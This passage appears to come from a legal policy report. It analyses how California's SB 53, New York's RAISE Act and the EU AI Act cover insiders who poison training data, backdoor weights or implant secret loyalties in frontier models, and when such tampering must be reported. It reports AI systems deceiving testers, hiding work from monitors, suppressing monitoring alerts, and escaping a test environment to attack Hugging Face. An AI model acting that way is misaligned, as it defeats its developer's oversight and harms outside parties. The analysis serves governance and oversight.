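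The clause probably protects a frontier model during training, although a literal reading could exclude most of that period. The act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a half-finished model may not have reached that figure. That reading would have the odd result of leaving the weights unprotected while engineers are changing them most. The definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only begun training and intends to exceed the threshold, which suggests that the legislature wanted the duties to start early. The act also instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

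The word "unreleased" is a more serious limit. The act does not define it, but weights that a company has published for anyone to download are released on any reading. Like the Code's exemption for weaker models, this limit makes more sense for theft than for tampering. If an employee replaced the official download with a backdoored version, thousands of users might install it, and the clause would not apply because the weights were already public.

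Most of the best-known chatbots run only on the developer's servers, and for these the word "unreleased" is ambiguous in much the same way as in the Code's "unreleased model parameters". Elsewhere, SB 53 requires developers to publish the "release date of the frontier model", even for models that nobody outside the company can download, so "release" there must mean launch. If it means the same in the clause on weights, protection ends on the day customers start using the model. The better reading is that "unreleased" describes the weights, because a company that launches a chatbot has released a service but not the weights. A developer could still base its framework on the narrower reading and defend it in court.

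### Poisoned data in an approved training run

In the lone-engineer case, the developer trains the model on the poisoned data in a run it has approved. If that run counts as an "unauthorized modification" of the weights, the developer's framework must describe how it protects its training data. Otherwise, the developer can restrict access to the weights and leave the data out of the framework.

The act's definition supports the broader reading. Weights are numbers "adjusted through training", so a training run modifies them, and the remaining question is whether anyone authorised this modification. The managers approved a run on the dataset they believed they had, and would have stopped it if they had known about the hidden examples. A finance director who signs a batch of payments has not really authorised the one that a clerk slipped in under a false name. The clause would also do little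 about "internal parties" if an insider could avoid it by changing the data, which is often easier to reach than the weights.

The company's lawyer would reply that a developer authorises a training run as a whole, not the final value of each weight, which nobody can predict. If unexpected and unwanted data made the resulting weights unauthorised, wrongly labelled examples would too, and developers would have to treat ordinary mistakes as security failures. The clause refers to securing weights against modification or "transfer", which suggests a stored file that the company keeps secure. The legislature could also have mentioned training data, as the EU did in the recital on cybersecurity and the article on data poisoning.

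The point about mistakes is the easiest to answer. An annotator who mislabels an example is still doing the job the company gave him, while the engineer is deliberately using her access for something the company would forbid. But this answer makes authorisation depend on her purpose, which a company's access rules may not mention. If the rule is that post-training staff may edit post-training data, her edits comply with its wording.

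The broader reading seems right where someone deliberately poisons the data and conceals it, because the approval was based on a false understanding of what the model would learn. But a court might well disagree, and a developer whose framework covered only the weights would have a reasonable defence. A developer could remove most of the doubt by stating in its framework that no one may add training data without review and that permission to edit data does not cover concealed changes. It would then have to comply with those rules whatever "unauthorized modification" means.

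### Enforcing the rules inside the company

Section 22757.12(a)(9) requires the framework to describe "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". This matters for insiders because a control is of little use if the people it restricts can ignore it. A developer might assign one team to compare each released model with the approved version, or have someone outside the training team read the access logs. xAI said that an employee circumvented its review process for Grok's prompts in May 2025. Governance practices ought to catch this, but the duty covers only the processes the act lists, and prompt review is not one of them.

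After the incident, xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change prompts without review. SB 53 does not make such a public statement binding, because the duty to comply applies to the developer's framework. If a developer put the same promise in its framework, the Attorney General could try to enforce it. The developer might object that prompt review is unrelated to catastrophic risk and so was never truly part of the framework, even if it appeared in the same document. That objection would be weak for a model that could help with a cyberattack, because an employee could edit the prompt to tell the model to stop refusing requests for such help.

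It is less clear whether a company breaks its framework when an employee breaks one of its rules. The answer probably depends on how the company worded its promise. If it wrote "no change will be made without a second approval", it promised a result, and an engineer's unapproved change breaks that promise. If it wrote "we require a second approval and audit the records monthly", it promised a process, and as long as it followed that process, it can argue that only the engineer failed to comply. If it skipped the audits, it is in breach even if nobody tampered with anything.

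Section 22757.12(a)(10) requires the developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. In the executive case, the company uses the secretly loyal model for its own research. If the model hides some of its work from the company's monitors to help the chief executive, it is circumventing oversight, whatever the cause. The clause therefore covers a consequence of tampering that the clause on weights may not cover.

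But the framework need only address catastrophic risks, and the company writing it may be concerned about a different danger. A company worried about a model that resists being switched off will design tests for that. The model in the executive case might accept shutdown and still slant its research advice towards the chief executive's interests, so a company could assess internal use conscientiously without ever testing for that bias.

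### Where New York goes further

In the New York State Senate's official text of S8828, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, the clauses on weights, internal governance and internal use are identical to California's. New York's weights clause therefore also does not cover the system prompt, the smaller models or the published weights. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* summarises the weights clause as "implementing cybersecurity practices", which makes it sound like a free-standing security duty. The duty to implement comes from the opening of the section, which requires a developer to implement whatever framework it has written.

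Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, noted that some differences between the two laws could still affect companies. One is that California requires a framework describing how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it. A sentence promising appropriate measures against insider threats might satisfy California, but it is hard to see how it could satisfy New York, because it contains no detail. "Handles" also suggests what a company actually does, whereas an approach may be only a general attitude. Companies will probably prefer to publish one framework for both states, so New York's wording may give Californians more detail too. But New York permits redactions for cybersecurity, so some of that detail may never become public.

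New York's new office could make rules clarifying that a model running on the developer's servers still has unreleased weights, or that hidden training data can make a modification unauthorised. The RAISE Act also lets it consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks. The office probably could not order background checks or a second approval for changes, because the act gives it no general power to set security standards. California has no comparable rulemaking power over frameworks. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to some definitions each year, but these are only the ones that determine which models and developers SB 53 covers and do not include the meaning of "unreleased".

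New York's act also differs from SB 53 in preserving a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for alleged harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. In the lone-engineer case, the company would naturally blame the engineer. The provision concerns responsibility for harm, so it would not answer a charge that the company had failed to carry out the checks in its framework. A developer in California could presumably blame the engineer too, although SB 53 has no such provision.

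### Reading a promise about insiders

Because both states leave so much to the developer, protection against staff tampering depends on the current text of each company's framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI can each choose what to cover, and can change it whenever they revise their frameworks. A phrase such as "we protect our weights against insider threats" leaves out most of the important details.

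The value of a company's promise to guard against insiders depends partly on which insiders it means. A control that stops a salesperson from opening the model weights doesn't stop an engineer who needs them for her work. Requiring two approvals protects against one dishonest engineer but not two who cooperate, and neither control restrains a chief executive who can order staff to ignore it. A framework may exclude the most capable insiders openly, by stating that they are outside the level of security it aims for, or in effect, by promising only measures that they can easily get around.

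The promised measures may prevent theft of a model without preventing its alteration. Encrypting stored weights, like the Code's cap on output rates, does little to stop an insider who has the key from changing the model in place. To cover all three test cases, a company's framework would need to include the defences that the Code's appendix omits, such as a second reviewer and a secure log of changes, and extend them to training data and system prompts.

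Finally, a framework may apply its stricter security only to models that reach a certain level of danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for classifying and controlling dangerous models, works partly in this way. A model rated "High" is supposed to receive tighter security controls, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. Such a threshold also suits theft better than tampering, since a hidden bias could do a great deal of harm in a model of modest ability with a hundred million users. The clause on weights has no such threshold, so a framework should describe some protection for every frontier model before release, even if it reserves the strictest measures for a few.

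### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over a framework under SB 53 shows how a company might defend a doubtful reading of its own promises, though it did not involve an insider. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI released the model without them. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research.

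OpenAI had applied some protections. Its *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. Both target customers who misuse the model, but the complaint was about a model that misbehaves on its own.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards applied only to a model that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks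 for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release anyway. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

According to Gallagher, who gives the complainant's side on behalf of the Midas Project, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on a later page that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. She also points out that no independent body can settle such a disagreement before a model is released.

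SB 53 excuses a false statement about a framework if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but contains no such excuse for failing to follow the framework. If the dispute reached a court that preferred the Midas Project's reading, the court could find a breach and consider OpenAI's honest mistake only in judging how severe the breach was. OpenAI also tried to clarify the rule in a safety report. If the clarification materially changed the rule, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework with a justification. If it changed nothing, it was only OpenAI's opinion of what the framework meant.

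A promise about insiders would be open to the same kind of argument. If a company promised to guard against "insiders with access to model weights" and an engineer then poisoned a dataset, the company could argue that the promise didn't cover her because she had access only to data. The safeguards in dispute are also relevant to tampering. A check designed to catch a deceptive model might give the first sign that something is wrong, though it won't show who corrupted the model.

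### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

The argument about autonomy resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading of the framework supported the experts' conclusion, and added that models that had operated for days clearly had long-range autonomy. But he accepted that the threshold left room for dispute, because it referred to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not say directly whether the models had reached Critical, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers.

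That article describes the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment rather than a legal requirement, while Nolan's report in February called OpenAI's safety commitments legally binding in California. Both are partly right, because OpenAI chose what to promise, but SB 53 requires it to keep any promises it publishes as its frontier AI framework.

In August OpenAI paused some of its training and began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that another model, Astra, was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The announcement did not settle whether the models in the July attack had also met it.

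California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. The cover of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law but not SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law allows a plaintiff to rely on breaches of other statutes. The older laws offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), whereas SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty when a developer breaks its own framework.

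The complaint alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also claims that the company's safety assurances were deceptive. His office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about such incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made extensive and transparent efforts to address it.

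The allegations concern agents that no employee told to attack anyone, so the case is not about insider tampering, but it is relevant to how well a developer can supervise its own systems. If OpenAI's monitoring did miss hundreds of agents attacking another company, it might not notice a careful engineer making a small change to a dataset.

### Disputes at other companies

Gallagher makes similar complaints about Google and xAI, but none about Meta. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations.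 A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had already been running on this model before it was announced, which is plausible but not established. Undisclosed model changes would make tampering hard to detect, because testing one set of weights doesn't show whether another has been tampered with.

xAI's framework of August 2025 prohibited the release of a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. One week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a coding model. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so this could not have breached it. The same conduct today could, unless the framework contained the exception that xAI claimed.

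Gallagher's complaint about Anthropic is different and more relevant to insider tampering. Anthropic had long published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked specific safeguards to specific capabilities. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law. Gallagher describes this second document as much thinner, with defined risk levels but no binding mitigations for them. In February 2026, Anthropic also removed the Responsible Scaling Policy's promise to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

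Under SB 53, a company can publish a frontier AI framework and also keep a separate, stricter policy. The law requires the company to follow its framework, but the stricter policy is voluntary unless the framework incorporates it. If a company promised detailed checks of its training data for tampering only in the voluntary policy, it could drop them without violating its framework, though it still could not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

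## Must tampering be reported once it is discovered?

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. A company that finds a backdoor in its own model might expect this duty to apply, but the definition leaves out most tampering that has not yet hurt anyone. In AGORA's copy of the act, section 22757.11(d) lists four kinds of incident:

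- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

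Only the category for weights describes something an insider might do. An engineer who swaps an approved model for a backdoored copy has modified its weights without authority, but the company does not have to report this until someone is killed or hurt, though a single minor injury is enough. If the backdoor made a hospital's software give one patient a harmful dose, the company would have to report it. If the backdoor let thieves empty a bank's accounts, this category would not apply, because it does not cover loss of property, although the wider definition in the act's whistleblower chapter does.

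The legislature seems to have chosen this limit deliberately. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually result in harm. It would therefore be hard to argue that the words about death and injury apply only to exfiltration, and that unauthorised modification is reportable even if it causes neither.

The category for harm from a catastrophic risk also requires that harm has already happened, though it is less clear how much. Suppose a backdoored model attacks an electricity company without supervision. The attack could have caused a billion dollars of damage, but the company's engineers contain it at a cost of five million. The developer could say that no catastrophic risk materialised, because the act defines one using a threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. The Attorney General could reply that the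 feared event did occur, and that the category refers only to "harm". The developer's reading fits the definition better, but the Attorney General's would give the state earlier warning of dangerous models, and courts must construe the act liberally.

SB 53 does not define loss of control. If an engineer hides a backdoor in a company's model, the company has arguably lost control of it, at least when the trigger appears, because the model then does something no manager approved. But the law requires the company to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

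The need for prior injury also weakens the act's emergency rule. A developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it learns that a critical safety incident could very soon kill or seriously injure someone, but the rule applies only if there is already such an incident. In the lone-engineer case, the colleague might find that the flawed code runs a hospital's ventilators and that criminals have begun to probe it. Read literally, the 24-hour rule would not apply, because no patient has been harmed yet and the backdoor probably fits no other category of incident. A court might well try to avoid that result, and most companies would surely call the hospital anyway.

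### Does a secretly loyal model deceive its developer?

A model's deception of its developer can be a critical safety incident before the model harms anyone, so this category is the most likely to cover a secret loyalty.

A secretly loyal model that denies its loyalty when a tester asks, or behaves well because it has recognised a test, is using a deceptive technique in the ordinary sense. But the backdoored model in the lone-engineer case writes sound code for most customers and flawed code for one, and it need not mislead anyone about this. It only learned a pattern from an engineer who deceived the company. The act refers to a model that "uses" deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls, which suggests that the deception must serve that purpose. It may therefore not be enough that a model behaves properly until its trigger appears, even if one could say that this deceives the people who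 test it.

There must also be some control or monitoring for the model to subvert. A model that deletes a log or tricks a monitoring system into ignoring its outputs has plainly subverted monitoring. But a model that slants its advice to customers may not have subverted anything, because the company may have no check for slanted advice. A developer with poor monitoring is therefore less likely to have a reportable incident than one with good monitoring.

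The exception for tests has a sensible purpose, since researchers deliberately provoke models into deceiving them and the state would learn little from a report of every such experiment. But testers will often find a secret loyalty by giving the model a chance to help a suspected principal. The company could then say that it had seen the deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Someone would have to search the records to find out whether the model had done the same in ordinary use. SB 53 does not expressly require such a search, although a large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies critical safety incidents.

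Even then, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that would break into a rival's computers for its principal could meet this test if the likely damage were large enough, but one that only recommends its principal's products could not. Many cases would be less clear. If a highly capable model had a hidden loyalty but had so far done its principal only small favours, experts could reasonably disagree about whether there was a serious risk that it would evade control or it was just a biased product. The developer makes that judgement first, and if it decides not to report, the state may never learn of the loyalty.

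A secretly loyal model can therefore meet the definition if it actively hides from its developer's monitors and is capable enough to be dangerous. The executive case is harder, because the man who ordered the deception also runs the developer that the model is supposedly deceiving.

### Fifteen days or 72 hours

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it, but does not explain what discovery means when one of the company's own employees caused the incident. An engineer who plants a backdoor knows about it from the start, and courts often treat a company as knowing what its employees know, though they commonly make an exception for an employee who acts against the company's interests. If someone were later injured, the 15 days would probably start when other staff learned of both the injury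 and its connection to the model.

New York allows much less time. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California, but the developer must report it to the new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The act does not specify which moment governs if they differ. The earlier one makes more sense, because a company nearly always learns the facts before it reaches a formal conclusion, and could otherwise put off the deadline by not finishing its investigation. California's word "discovering" is more open to that tactic.

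New York has the same 24-hour rule as California for imminent danger, with the same weakness. New York's shorter deadline does not make the definition cover more tampering. Its office has the power to consider further reporting requirements, and might be able to use it to ask about tampering that a company caught in time.

Both states exempt developers' reports from disclosure under their public records laws. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary, anonymised and aggregated, of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's office must do the same from 1 January 2028. Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents in both states, but the offices do not have to review those reports.

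California might also learn of tampering from developers' risk summaries, which are separate from incident reports. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. If a company found a secret loyalty in a model that its researchers were using, and reassessed the risk as a result, the summary should reflect this. But the company could decide that the loyalty posed no catastrophic risk, and the act does not require the summary to explain how the problem arose. New York requires the same summaries, but its office must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

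### Serious incidents in the EU

Under Article 55(1) of the AI Act, as published by the European Union (2024), the provider of a systemic-risk model must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. It must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

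- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is much wider than the American definition. Property damage counts without a billion-dollar minimum, and so do some non-physical harms. If an engineer secretly trained a model to mark down job applicants of a particular ethnic origin, and employers relied on it, the result could infringe EU equality law. If it did, the provider would have to report a serious incident even though nobody was injured. But one of the four harms must still occur, so a backdoor that a colleague finds before it causes any of them is not a serious incident. It is not a critical safety incident in California for the same basic reason.

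The Act sets no fixed deadline for reports about systemic-risk models. Measure 9.3 of the Code does, and Zacherl's copy gives the following limits for the initial report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

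The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware of the model's involvement, though exceptional circumstances can excuse a delay. A signatory must report even if it only suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that the model caused the harm. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Under the Code, a company would find it hard to report a harmful incident honestly without mentioning the tampering that caused it. The initial report must describe the chain of events that led to the incident, and the final report must analyse its root cause, including any failure or circumvention of the company's protections. A company that knew an engineer had planted a backdoor but blamed a software error would break that commitment.

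### When staff breach the model

The five-day deadline does not fit insider tampering well. It applies when a model's involvement "led to" a serious cybersecurity breach, as when a model hacks a hospital. An employee who secretly alters a model also breaches the company's security, but that breach comes first, and the model may not do anything harmful until much later.

The Code's own example weakens this objection. Serious cybersecurity breaches include "the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", which the glossary defines to include access or transfer by "an unauthorised actor" as well as by the model itself. When a thief copies the weights, the model is involved only as the thing stolen. The drafters evidently considered that enough, so one can argue that a model is involved in the same way when staff corrupt it. If an employee got into the weight store without permission and altered the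 model, that could fall within the definition even if he copied nothing.

The lone-engineer case is harder to fit within the definition. The engineer never opened the weights, and the company had given her permission to edit the data. The definition also covers "associated assets", which might include training data, but for it to apply, the company would still have to treat her as unauthorised because of her intent.

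From the customer's position, though, the model has deliberately put a security flaw into their software. Some security specialists would call that a supply-chain attack even before anyone exploited the flaw. If they are right, the model has already carried out a cyberattack and the company has five days to report it. The company could answer, probably more accurately, that a flaw is not a breach until someone gets in. But it would be taking a risk by relying on that argument when it had just found deliberate sabotage in a customer's code.

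Article 3(49) weakens both arguments because it does not list cybersecurity breaches among its harms, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over the Code's own wording. A provider could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it leads to one of the four harms, and that the Code merely sets a shorter deadline for such cases. But signatories accepted the measure as written, and it lists a breach as reportable in its own right, alongside death and damage to infrastructure.

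The Commission's later documents do little to settle this. On 4 November 2025 it published a template for reporting serious incidents that involve systemic-risk models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template follows the list of information in the Code, and a form cannot widen the legal definition. It might make companies, including those that suspect their own staff, more willing to report, since the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

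The Commission also issued draft guidance in September 2025 on Article 73, the equivalent reporting duty for high-risk systems. In the draft, the European Commission (2025) says the guidance does not cover reports under Article 55. According to the Commission's announcement, the draft clarifies definitions and gives practical examples, which could still help providers of systemic-risk models because Article 3(49) defines serious incidents for the whole Act.

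### Near misses and the Model Report

A signatory to the Code may have to tell the AI Office about tampering even if it causes no serious incident. Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the model's systemic risks. One of the Measure's examples is a "near miss", which the glossary defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have materialised but did not. The Code does not require a separate report of a near miss.

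In the lone-engineer case, the colleague's discovery could well count as a near miss. If the customer ran a power grid, someone who exploited the flaw might have caused serious and irreversible disruption. The discovery would also undermine the company's safety case, which assumed that the model behaved as it had in testing and that the company's checks on training data worked. The company would then have to revise the Model Report and include a changelog explaining how and why, which would be difficult to write honestly without mentioning the backdoor.

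The AI Office would receive all this without redactions, except any that national security law required. Under Measure 7.7, the company must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of a "confirmed" update. An update is confirmed once it has the approvals required by the company's own procedures, and the Code requires only that this happen within "a reasonable amount of time". A company could therefore spend weeks investigating before the five days began, whereas a serious incident would have a fixed deadline. Managers could also delay the process by withholding their approval.

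A company may have less freedom if it retrains the model to remove the backdoor, because the change may itself require an updated Model Report. Where a deliberate change triggers an update, the signatory must finish the update and a full risk assessment before it releases the changed model. This could discourage a quick, quiet fix, but it could also leave customers with a backdoored model for longer unless the company withdrew it in the meantime. For its most capable models, a signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. One exception applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what its setting allows it to do) have not changed since the last report. A company that has just learned of a backdoor might claim this exception by arguing that the model has not changed, even though its last report described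 the model wrongly.

The duty to keep a Model Report up to date covers more models than the Code's security rules do, because the exemption for models weaker than a freely downloadable one applies only to those rules (Commitment 6). But whether tampering requires an update depends on systemic risk. If the backdoor affected one small retailer and could not have caused any of the harms in Article 3(49), the company could reasonably treat it as an ordinary security problem and not update the report.

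A company that has not signed the Code has not agreed to update its Model Report after a near miss. It must still report serious incidents under Article 55. The AI Office could also request information about tampering, but it would need to know or suspect that tampering had occurred.

### Did companies report the attacks of 2026?

Incidents in which AI models attacked outside systems give some idea of how these thresholds work in practice, although no employee had told the models to attack. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours, according to a Hugging Face post quoted by KQED. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a California legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported.

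Most of the categories clearly did not apply, since the public accounts describe no deaths, injuries or damage on the scale of a billion dollars. The deception category is harder to rule out, because the models escaped unnoticed from a test of their hacking ability, not one designed to make them deceive their developer. Snow's office may have thought that escaping through a software flaw is not deception, or that the attack did not demonstrate enough additional catastrophic risk. Either reading would be narrow and would make the category harder to apply to secret loyalties. But Snow's statement does not bind a court, and the Attorney General, not his office, enforces the act.

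The Attorney General has since described OpenAI's models in language close to that of the statute. His lawsuit accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", the Associated Press reported. He also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent used that ability deceptively outside a suitable test, OpenAI's duty to report it would depend mainly on whether the agent's conduct demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. However, the introduction to the complaint does not mention a missed deadline under SB 53.

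According to the California Department of Justice, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. SB 53 includes loss of control in its definition of a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI may not have had to report any of these cases to California under that category.

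Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did, and none of the breakouts triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which drew on Politico's reporting. Because the state keeps incident reports confidential, a company may have filed one anyway without outsiders knowing. The public learned of many breakouts only because the companies chose to disclose them, often weeks or months later, and learned of some only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

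Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 a month after learning of the Hugging Face attack. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". That threshold is much lower than SB 53's, but the promise is voluntary and concerns models that misbehave. A similar promise about staff who tamper with models would be at least as useful, because a company has more reason to be embarrassed by its employees than by its models.

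The Hugging Face attack fits the EU Code much better than it fits SB 53. Measure 9.3 lists cyberattacks as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, and Commitment 9 covers the entire life of a model, so it covers testing. As a signatory, OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to report the attack within five days, although it could have argued that none of the harms in Article 3(49) had occurred. There appears to be no public information on whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported its incidents to the AI Office. New York's reporting rules do not apply until January 2027. If New York's office reads the shared definition as Snow's did, an identical attack after that date will not have to be reported there either.

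### Applying the rules to the three cases

In the prompt-edit case, neither state law would require a report, because the employee did not touch the weights, nobody was injured, and the model did not deceive its developer. In the EU, reporting would depend on whether the posts infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights. A day of irrelevant claims about South Africa probably did not, although an edit that made a chatbot discriminate against some of its users might. The Model Report must contain the system prompt, but the company could restore the approved version before it had any reason to update the report.

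In the executive case, reporting depends on someone outside the chief executive's circle finding the loyalty and having enough authority to act. The table applies only when both conditions are met.

| Test case | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone engineer: backdoor found before anyone comes to harm | Probably no report. If someone is later injured, 15 days, provided poisoning the data counts as modifying the weights or the company has lost control of the model | Same definition; 72 hours if an injury makes it reportable | Probably not a serious incident, though the five-day rule is arguable. A signatory may have to update its Model Report if the flaw could have caused a serious incident |
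| Prompt edit: unauthorised change reversed within about a day | No report | No report | Probably no report, unless the posts infringed fundamental-rights obligations |
| Executive: secret loyalty with no identifiable victim | Reportable within 15 days only if the model deceives the developer to subvert its controls and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Same test; 72 hours | Reportable if the loyalty leads to one of the four harms. Otherwise, a signatory should update its Model Report if the loyalty undermines its case that systemic risks are acceptable |

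## Would a hidden loyalty break the transparency rules or the EU ban on manipulative AI?

All three laws require developers to describe their models, even if nothing has gone wrong. A company that releases a secretly loyal model may therefore have misdescribed it. This breaks the law only if the company had to describe the loyalty and, in some cases, only if it knew or should have known about it.

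| Document | What it must contain about intended behaviour | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (SB 53 and RAISE Act) | Intended uses and general restrictions on use; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | The public |
| Technical documentation (AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI) | The tasks the model is meant to perform, the main design choices, and what the model is designed to optimise for | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
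| Information for companies that build on the model (AI Act, Article 53) | Enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations | Those companies |
| Model Report (the Code, Measure 7.1) | The principles the model is meant to follow, and its system prompt | The AI Office |
| Disclosure statement (RAISE Act) | Nothing about behaviour; it names the developer's main owners | New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services |

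### What the American reports reveal

Under SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Most of the required items are basic product information, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can include all this in the system card, the safety document that most large developers already publish with a new model. Morrison Foerster notes that New York requires an identical report.

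A secret loyalty could directly falsify only one of the product items, the model's "intended uses". Most readers would take this to mean what customers can do with the model, such as writing code or summarising documents, and a company could list those uses truthfully while the model secretly served someone else. The item appears in a list with languages and output formats, which also suggests that the legislature was asking about the product's purpose rather than hidden motives. One could argue that if the person who runs the company means to use the model to advance his own interests, that is an intended use too, and the report has left out the most important one. But that argument fails in the lone-engineer case, because the company never intended the backdoor.

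A change to the system prompt would require a new report only if it produced a "substantially modified version" of the model. Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides this, and few would count an instruction that lasted a day as a substantial modification.

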